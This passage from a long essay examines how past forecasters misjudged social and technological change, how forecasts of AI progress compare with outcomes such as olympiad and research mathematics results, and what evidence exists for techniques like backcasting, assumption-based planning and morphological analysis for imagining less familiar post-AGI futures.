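All three writers' predictions were less accurate when they involved people. Wise likewise found that predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. But neither result shows that forecasters underestimated social change, since they could have overestimated it instead.

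Some forecasters predicted too much change because they assumed a recent trend would continue. *What we got wrong*, an analysis from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, recalls that rising divorce rates from the 1960s led several futurists to predict the end of marriage. Marriage rates fell by about half and then stabilised. The same analysis says that no futurist anticipated women's part in the workforce, yet it also quotes a 1983 article that overestimated it. The article warned that, at the pace of the previous two decades, American wives aged 25 to 44 would be as likely to work as husbands within 15 years. The rise levelled off well short of that.

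Some forecasters got social change roughly right. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* credits Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock* (1970), with noticing the growth of divorce and temporary work. Forecasters also sometimes expected too little from gadgets, since mobile phones and televisions came sooner than predicted.

The physicist Gerard O'Neill held the opposite of Vanderbilt's view. In 1981 he wrote that most earlier futurists had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology. He tried to correct for this and predicted that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.

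These examples better fit a slightly different rule: forecasters extend whatever is already changing and overlook whatever isn't. Toffler noted that the top speed of human travel had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to imagine what came next. The 1983 article did the same with women's employment, which had been rising for decades. The makers of the office film may have seen the lack of women as a fixed part of office life. This rule also benefits from hindsight, and nobody has tested it on forecasts chosen in advance.

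It would also explain mistakes that combine too much change with too little. In 1998 the futurist Patrick Dixon saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have very many of them by 2005. He was right about the price, but he imagined more of a familiar object just as people were about to stop needing it. A writer who fills the world after AGI with millions of AI employees could be making a similar mistake.

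### Forecasts about AI

Early forecasts of machine intelligence were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man could do within 20 years. Forecasters at British Telecom were also too optimistic in 2005, when they expected AI to be sitting in parliament by 2015.

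Driverless cars came late as well. Kurzweil expected them by 2010 and predicted they would be everywhere by 2019. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Recent forecasts about AI that does its work on a computer have underestimated progress. In August 2021, forecasters in a contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. It scored 50.3%. The same forecasters were slightly too optimistic about another task, recognising pictures altered to fool the AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in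 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Research mathematics produced an even larger surprise. In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave a median date of about 2060 for AI that could routinely come up with and prove theorems worthy of top journals. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and at the earlier rate fewer than one would have been expected. The survey question was about AI working on its own, and people guided some of the 2026 work, but the researchers' median date was still about three decades too late.

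Like the test in which AI models dated scientific advances, these comparisons make forecasters look more cautious than they were, because a forecast for 2060 can already be proved too late but not yet too early. Forecasts with near dates can be proved wrong in either direction. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and no robot did. Together with the record on cars, this suggests that people have expected too much from machines that must act in the physical world and too little from those that work with symbols. But this pattern rests on a handful of forecasts, and the best examples of work with symbols come mostly from mathematics.

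All these forecasts also concern what AI can do, whereas pictures of a post-AGI world are mainly about how people live. We can't tell from a count of solved problems whether universities will still employ mathematicians in 2040. The scores for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein suggest that how people live is harder to predict.

### The case for expecting continuity

Many forecasters who expected too much change had a reason to think their own time was different. Toffler wrote in 1970 that "technology feeds on itself", and Kurzweil has argued since 1990 that progress speeds up further progress. People who expect AGI to transform society use a similar argument, and they should want to know why earlier forecasts based on it failed. Many failed because people didn't want the product or wouldn't buy it at the price. Kay cites automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible in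 1998 but which customers did not want.

Betting on continuity has also worked well. The economist Bryan Caplan won the first 23 public bets he settled, mostly by taking the cautious side against someone with a bold opinion. Schnaars ended his book by advising companies to assume that the future will be similar to the present.

But Caplan could choose which bets to accept, and Luu points out that Caplan's method can't predict a big change until it is already very likely. In January 2023, for example, after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

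A forecaster can accept the case for continuity and still expect striking inventions. That case is strongest for things that depend on what people want and are used to, such as families, meals and perhaps some kinds of work. It is much weaker as a prediction of what machines will be able to do.

### The case that AGI is different

Computing is the main exception to the record of excessive optimism, and AGI would be a product of computing. Schnaars himself wrote that computing was the only industry in which dazzling predictions had consistently come true. In 1962 the computer pioneer John Mauchly said that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s, which was only a decade or two too early. In *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, Schnaars and Carvalho (2004) concluded that it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change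 people's lives.

*How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes* suggests a reason for the exception. Many industries benefited from better computers and so had an incentive to support their development, and much of the improvement didn't require consumers to change their habits. A faster chip was useful to any company that already had a computer, unlike the picture telephone, which needed millions of customers to want it.

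AGI could extend this exception to the rest of the economy. People had to invent, build, sell and learn to use earlier machines, and each step moved at human speed. If AI did all of that work, we could infer little from past failures about how soon something technically possible would exist, except where physical or legal delays remained. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about medicine and materials might then look premature rather than foolish, as the picture telephone does now.

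This argument is strongest for goods that people already want but can't yet have, such as a cure for a disease. Cheaper intelligence doesn't make people want to live under the sea. But people's wants would limit change only while people were the customers and had some say over what AI did. A forecaster who relies on human habits to keep the world familiar is therefore also predicting that humans will keep that influence.

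### Data that could separate the two

Old forecasts could help decide between these views if researchers recorded why each one failed. They could mark each missing innovation on the 1967 list as physically impossible, too difficult for the researchers of the time, too expensive, illegal or unwanted. If most were too difficult or too expensive, AGI might remove the obstacles, and the poor record would be a weak argument for continuity. If most were unwanted, the argument would be a much stronger one.

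Researchers would also need to count the changes that forecasters missed. They could ask historians who have not seen any forecasts to list the 50 most important changes in daily life between 1967 and 2000, and check how many appear in books from the 1960s. A proper test of Vanderbilt's idea would compare the missed changes with the predicted changes that never happened, separately for areas such as transport and family life.

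Mathematics may provide the earliest evidence about AI itself, because AI has already achieved results there decades earlier than forecast. People on both sides could record now how many mathematicians they expect universities to employ in 2031, what share of papers will have a human author, and how many students will choose the subject. If all three stayed close to their present levels while AI kept solving famous problems, that would support continuity even where AI has removed most of the human limits on discovery. Large changes within five years would support the other view, especially if they came sooner in mathematics than in subjects where AI had made less progress.

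## Tests of techniques for imagining less familiar futures

Suppose a writer imagines a city in 2060, long after AGI, where people take driverless trains to their offices, get the day's tasks from an AI manager, and all go home at six. The writer suspects that this is just present-day life with AI managing the work, and wants to imagine something less familiar.

Planners, psychologists and futures researchers have developed many techniques that might help people imagine less familiar futures. Some give the writer a different starting point. Others expose assumptions, make the writer produce several pictures of the future, or bring in ideas from other people. Researchers have tested only a few, and almost never by checking whether the resulting pictures came true.

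### Changing the starting point

Ward's experiments suggest that people invent things by taking the first usable example that comes to mind and changing parts of it. In 2004 Ward, Patterson and Sifonis tried to interrupt this habit by having some students think about living things in general instead of particular animals. Those students invented more original creatures.

The writer could treat the city in the same way, by asking what jobs, offices and managers are for. Jobs give people an income, company and something to do. Offices bring people together when they need to cooperate, and managers decide who does what. The writer then asks how people might get each of these if AI could do all cognitive work. Income might come from public payments, and company from neighbours and clubs. People with no tasks would not need managers. The new city may still be crowded, because people like living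 near each other, but it has no rush hour. The writer has removed the office and the commute but still assumes that people have the same needs as today, and those might also change by 2060.

In backcasting, people describe a future they want and then work backwards, asking what would have to happen at each stage to make the next one possible. Forecasters who start from today's city tend to keep its offices, but people who backcast have to decide whether the city should have any in 2060. If they want a city where nobody needs a wage, they might conclude that a fund must be paying every resident by 2050, and then ask who would have to set it up in the 2040s. This can reveal a route to a strange future, but it gives no reason to think that future is likely, because people chose it for being desirable.

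### Exposing assumptions

In 1993 James Dewar and colleagues at RAND published assumption-based planning, a method for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and look for any that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change without it, and vulnerable if it could fail within the plan's lifetime. The planners then choose signposts that would warn of failure, actions that would help the assumption hold, and preparations in case it fails.

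The picture of the city assumes that employers still want human workers. Everything else in the picture depends on this assumption, and AGI puts it in doubt, so the writer has to explain why the jobs still exist or remove them. Perhaps a law from 2041 requires every company to employ people, or customers pay more for human work. A steep fall in hiring of junior clerks would be a signpost that the assumption was failing.

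The writer may keep all the trains and offices after this exercise, but now has a reason for them. Assumption-based planning therefore addresses the bias toward the familiar more directly than techniques that only make a picture look different. Its weakness is that people can't examine an assumption they haven't noticed. The writer may list the assumptions that employers and wages exist but overlook the assumption that residents have human bodies.

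Causal layered analysis, which the futures researcher Sohail Inayatullah set out in 1998, is a way to find less obvious assumptions by working down through four layers. The top layer contains the complaints people make in public, such as that the AI managers in our city hand out unfair shifts. The second contains the systems that produce the complaint, such as employment law and the ownership of the AI. The third is the worldview that makes those systems seem natural, here that adults should earn their living. The fourth is a story or metaphor, perhaps that life is a ladder. The analyst then changes the metaphor and works back up through the layers. If life were a garden, residents might spend their days looking after something, and the complaints might be about neglect instead of shifts. But two analysts could easily find different metaphors in the same city, and it is hard to see how anyone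 could show that one of them was wrong.

### Producing several pictures

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, concluded that the many pictures of the future he had come across fell into four groups: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. People who use his method develop one picture of each kind. The city where everyone commutes to an AI boss is a growth picture. In a collapse, the power fails and residents repair old machines by hand. Under discipline, they ration AI and keep some work for people. After a transformation, most residents might not have bodies.

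Morphological analysis produces many more pictures. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s to work through every possible combination of a problem's parts. The writer lists the main features of the city, gives several options for each, and combines them in a grid.

| Feature | Original picture | Alternative | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | People, with AI overseeing them | AI, with people overseeing it | AI alone |
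| What people live on | Wages | Dividends or public payments | Free goods, without money |
| Why people travel | To get to work | To see each other | They seldom travel |
| Who lives there | Unenhanced humans | Humans and digital minds | Mostly digital minds |

This grid has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. If AI does all the work, people can't live on wages or travel to work, which rules out 15 combinations. The remaining 66 include the original city and 16 combinations that have nothing in common with it. In one of those 16, AI does all the work, people live on public payments and travel only to see friends, and most residents are digital.

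The writer still has to work out whether such a city makes sense. The grid also varies only the features the writer listed, and this one has no row for who governs the city or whether its inhabitants have separate minds. Some researchers do more than rule out impossible pairs. They use cross-impact balance analysis, in which experts judge how strongly each option favours or hinders the others, and then look for combinations whose options support one another.

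Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, recommend a simpler combination, pairing scenarios of how AI might develop with scenarios of the society it arrives in. They use the history of atomic technology to argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it emerges. The same AGI could have very different effects in a city at war and in one with a large public fund. A writer who imagines only the technology will probably set it in today's society by default.

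### Bringing in other people's ideas

People from other cultures may notice assumptions that the writer shares with everyone nearby. A facilitator could ask residents of Lagos, Osaka and Lima to describe the city of 2060, ideally separately before they meet, since groups tend to push members towards agreement. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* points out that participants often know things that scenario experts don't, but warns that people with only partial knowledge of a subject may produce images with little relation to how the world works.

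Fiction is another source of techniques. Since 2012, Ed Finn's Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University has run workshops where small teams of engineers, social scientists, artists and writers invent a future together. Each team starts with the big ideas that define its world, then adds a timeline, places, people and sources of conflict. Over the next few weeks, the participants write stories or essays set in that world. Story writers have to answer questions that a policy paper can leave open, such as who pays for an invention and who repairs it.

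Finn also helped to run a workshop for experts on nuclear weapons policy, who found it almost impossible to imagine a world without nuclear weapons. The organisers worked with novelists and futurists for several years, then commissioned writers, artists and policy experts to depict such a world. The legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that a short story showed him a connection in robotics law that he had never thought of. These accounts come from people who run or take part in such projects, and none includes a comparison group. Finn complains that killer robots and godlike machines still dominate fiction about AI, so a writer who looks to fiction for new ideas may still end up with *Terminator*, as many of the students in Budapest did.

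### Tests of variety

The best evidence that a technique can change what people imagine comes from tests of abstract instructions. Hao (2010), in *The Effects of Domain Knowledge and Instructional Manipulation on Creative Idea Generation*, asked 276 students in Shanghai to invent an alien animal and a new sport, with 20 minutes for each. For the animal task, a random third had to think of specific Earth animals. Another third had to think of what living things have in common, such as ways to take in food and sense their surroundings. The rest received no special guidance. Raters who did not know the purpose of the study scored the drawings for originality.

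| Alien animals | Abstract instruction | No guidance | Specific animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 3.66 | 3.20 |
| Drawings with eyes | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| Drawings with legs | 59% | 68% | 67% |
| Symmetrical drawings | 86% | 86% | 90% |

The abstract instruction made the animals more original and less likely to have eyes, but had no effect on symmetry, which people hardly ever mention when they describe animals. The small difference in legs could easily be due to chance. Even with the abstract instruction, 77% of the students said they had used ideas from specific Earth animals, often alongside general principles.

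Most of the new sports still involved competition, whichever instruction the students received. People may keep competition when they imagine new sports, just as they keep symmetry when they imagine new animals, and perhaps prices or governments when they imagine new cities. The abstract instruction did not make the sports impractical. Raters thought people would be slightly keener to play them (a score of 4.52) than the sports from students with no guidance (4.28).

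Hao also found that knowledge mattered. Biology students already tended to think in general principles, and the abstract instruction raised their originality score only from 4.36 to 4.50, but it cut the share of their animals with eyes from 71% to 31%. Although the two groups had only about 30 students each, these results suggest that a general originality rating can miss a large change in what people carry over. When biology students had to use specific animals, their score fell to 3.12, so asking experts to start with examples may keep them from using much of what they know.

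Hicham Ezzat and colleagues found that telling people to avoid common solutions made them more likely to get stuck on those solutions when the instructions described them in specific terms, and less likely when the descriptions were abstract. If this also applies to imagining the future, "don't include offices" would be a poor instruction for our writer, and "don't include places where people have to gather to earn a living" might work better.

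### Tests of judgement and confidence

In most trials of scenario planning, the best-known foresight technique, researchers give participants several scenarios and measure how their decisions change. This reveals little about whether the participants could have imagined such futures themselves.

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated that quality themselves, and people who have just worked through an elaborate procedure may think well of the result.

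Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with people making real plans. Three American transport agencies invited company executives, government planners and other experts to one-day workshops on what to build over the next 30 years. Each expert read one of three or four scenarios, discussed it with others who had read it, and voted on which investments would be useful in it. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios.

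Seeing several scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident on average. At one of the agencies, an ocean port, they changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which business students gave wider ranges for their forecasts after using scenarios, and a 1996 experiment in which psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like world population 50 years ahead. Only the 1996 experiment had a control group. So an author who works through several scenarios can't count on becoming less overconfident.

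The effect of a single scenario is more worrying. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so which scenario an expert got had nothing to do with how likely it was. Even so, their judgements tended to shift to suit the scenario they were given. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. Some of this may come from the discussions, because each group decided for itself which investments were useful or wasteful. But it fits the evidence that detailed stories seem more likely than they are. If our writer spent a day in the city of digital minds, they might start planning for it whether or not it was likely.

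Experts who were certain of a judgement beforehand changed it 37% of the time, compared with 71% for all judgements. So a scenario may have the least effect on people who are most certain that the future will or won't resemble the present.

After seeing several scenarios, experts at the third agency were more willing to keep their options open. The share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment, a commitment to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. Keeping options open could be sensible even if none of the scenarios happened. However, none of the three workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without any scenarios might have had as large an effect.

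*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a test in which players of a business simulation game had to change strategy to succeed. Those who imagined different futures found it easier to switch. The benefit came from a stronger belief in the new strategy and depended on how well the players had been doing. But any technique that encourages change will look effective in a game that rewards it. The researchers could have learned more by adding a second game in which the old strategy kept working.

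### Tests of accuracy

There is very little evidence that these techniques make pictures of the future more accurate. Tetlock's scenario exercises made experts less accurate, though he tried them on only two countries. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, compared an old foresight exercise on medical devices with what had happened since. They note that such comparisons are usually very difficult because a foresight exercise typically concerns something that happens once, whereas forecasters can check their judgement against recurring events.

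Many practitioners would say that these techniques shouldn't be judged by accuracy, because they are meant to widen the range of futures people prepare for. This is reasonable, but it makes the techniques harder to use as evidence in a dispute about bias. If a technique leads a writer to replace the commuters with digital minds, that shows the writer could imagine something else, but not that the commuters were a mistake.

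### Backcasting with AI experts

In the summer of 2022, Alexandra Köves and colleagues ran two one-day backcasting workshops in Hungary for people from business, universities and civil society whose work involved AI or technology more broadly. On the first day, participants described ideal futures in small groups, and the researchers combined these into a single vision. On the second day, participants set goals for 2060 and worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025.

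The resulting vision changes institutions considerably. The profit motive has weakened, society rewards useful activities beyond paid work, and people organise themselves into small communities that live in "liquid democracies". People can be "human beings rather than human doings". But the central characters are still autonomous humans who know they will die. Experts oversee AI that could develop itself, and the whole system exists for individual well-being. The researchers acknowledge that participants hardly discussed human augmentation, simulations or virtual environments.

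This is much further from the present than the robot dishwashers that many students in Budapest imagined. It is unclear whether backcasting made the difference, because the participants were professionals with two days to think and nobody ran the same workshops without it. The researchers still recommend it as a way to escape the influence of present circumstances. All of the participants were White and all but one were men, which the researchers count as a serious limitation. And because the method asks for an ideal future, the human control in these futures may reflect what participants wanted rather than what they expected or were able to imagine.

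Backcasting can also produce a chain of steps that could never happen. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop that combined backcasting with the study of history. Participants who want a new international agency by 2040, for instance, could look at how long such agencies have taken to set up.

### A list of changes that might come before AGI

Kokotajlo (2020) observes in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* that people usually imagine AGI arriving in a world much like the present. To counter this, Kokotajlo lists more than 40 things that might happen first and would matter for AI safety or policy, including a world government, genetic enhancement, much better tools for persuasion, cheap energy, a large war, and computers connected to living brain tissue. Someone with a plan for AGI can ask whether it would still work after each change.

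The list comes with a button that generates random futures from the probability users enter for each change. On average, the button would include two out of every 20 changes with a 10% chance, whereas a scenario such as *AI 2027* leaves out events that are each unlikely. Kokotajlo doubts that people can sample at random in their heads, and says that authors usually start with one important feature and invent a past to justify it. The button once produced futures so crazy that Kokotajlo concluded the probabilities were too high.

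The button treats the changes as independent, so it may combine a world government with a world war. To reduce this problem, users can generate only five years at a time and revise the probabilities before moving on. When Kokotajlo tried this in 2020, the button selected six changes for the years up to 2025, including better prediction tools and the automation of jobs. Kokotajlo turned them into a story in which Tesla finished its self-driving software in 2021 and ten million Americans had lost driving jobs by 2025. Neither happened. The button had supplied only the word "automation", and Kokotajlo added the driverless cars, presumably because they were the best-known example at the time. The list of possible changes also included software that understands human language, which the button happened not to select.

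In a discussion of *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* on the Alignment Forum, a reader questioned the claim that almost everyone expects the world to be different in important ways by the time AGI arrives. The reader assumed by default that it would not differ much in ways that mattered for strategy. Kokotajlo replied, "Maybe I was overconfident here."

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) takes up the same disagreement by comparing three possible sequences. AI could have modest effects until a sudden intelligence explosion, speed up the whole economy first, or first change how people find information and make decisions. Forethought worries that the sudden explosion gets too much attention, partly because a world that has hardly changed before AGI is easier to picture. Being easy to picture is a poor reason to expect a scenario, but it isn't a reason to doubt it either,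 so Forethought also argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps and that today's AI already seems close to being able to transform other areas.

All these possibilities concern the world before AGI. A writer who wants to know about 2060 could make a similar list for the years after AGI, though the probabilities would be much harder to estimate.

### Language models as scenario writers

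Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) recommend using AI agents for breadth and experts for judgement in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. A language model can write a thousand versions of a future city in an afternoon, but they won't necessarily be varied. Rettberg and Wigers found that a model gave thousands of stories the same plot. Models also tend to date scientific advances too late, so the cities they imagine for 2060 could be too familiar.

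One remedy would be to pick a combination at random from a morphological grid and have the model write only the story. The model could then not default to the city it usually chooses, although it might still fill the new one with its usual characters. A writer could also ask the model to find an unstated assumption in a human draft, which seems a better use of a system trained on far more text than any one person has read.

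Language models may help more with estimating probabilities. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, cites research in which people's forecasts became 23% more accurate, and no less diverse, when a language model assisted them. But that research used questions that somebody had already thought to ask. Pérez-Ortiz also warns that forecasts can be self-fulfilling if decision-makers and markets act on them. If thousands of planners asked the same model what cities will be like in 2060, they might all plan for the same kind of city and so help bring it about.

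### Biases within the techniques

People bring their biases to the techniques they use. In *Expert biases in technology foresight*, Bonaccorsi, Apreda and Fantoni (2020) review several biases that can distort almost every stage of a foresight exercise. Anchoring may lead a group to judge every other picture of the future against the first one it discusses. Desirability bias could lead railway planners who like trains to keep them in our city. Because of the false consensus effect, people who enjoy their jobs may assume that nearly everyone would want to keep working.

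Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke (2020), in *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes*, point out that earlier studies often asked whether scenarios reduce bias but did not examine the biases that affect people as they write them. They consider how each bias might help or hinder at each step of the process. Optimism, for example, might keep a group working on an unusual future that it would otherwise drop. *Seeing the future through colored glasses*, a more recent review, argues that practitioners who know about such biases could uncover neglected possibilities. Such knowledge may help, but it is often not enough to correct a bias, as the experiments on exponential growth suggest.

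A technique can also replace one stock image with another. Suppose 80 out of 100 people picture offices in 2060, and after all 100 try a new method, 80 picture a single shared mind. Raters would probably score the new pictures as more original, but they are no more varied than the old ones, and the shared mind may have come from an old film. Dator's method is especially prone to this because each of its four headings already has a famous example, so a group in a hurry can fill them all without inventing anything.

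People can easily mistake a strange picture of the future for an accurate one because it took effort to imagine. A writer who has spent a week imagining a city of digital minds will know many reasons it could exist, but will not have looked as hard for reasons people might still take the train to work.

### What a good trial would measure

Researchers could give 400 people the same description of AGI and ask each for a picture of a city in 2060. One random group would then revise their pictures using abstract questions, another using assumption-based planning, and a third using a morphological grid. A fourth group would need to revise theirs for the same length of time without any technique, because people may improve their pictures just by thinking again.

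Coders who did not know which group a picture came from would record whether it included jobs, wages, companies, elections and unenhanced humans. They would count how many of these each person had changed, and how many different combinations each group had produced, to check whether everyone had moved to the same new picture. They would also record whether the person gave a reason for each feature, familiar or strange. A technique would correct the bias if it reduced the number of unexplained familiar features without increasing the number of unexplained strange ones.

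To measure confidence, the researchers could ask participants for probabilities before and after they use a technique, and check that the probabilities of rival outcomes add up to 100%. They could repeat the questions six months later to see whether any changes last, since short-lived changes would be of little use for planning decades ahead.

Accuracy is the hardest to measure because predictions about 2060 can't be checked until then. Participants could instead forecast how AI will affect work in particular cities over the next two years. They could also read descriptions of real towns shortly before the arrival of electricity, a railway or a large factory, with the names and dates disguised, and predict what daily life was like 30 years later. The researchers would have to include towns where little changed as well as towns that changed a lot. Otherwise, any technique that made people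 predict more change would appear to make them more accurate.
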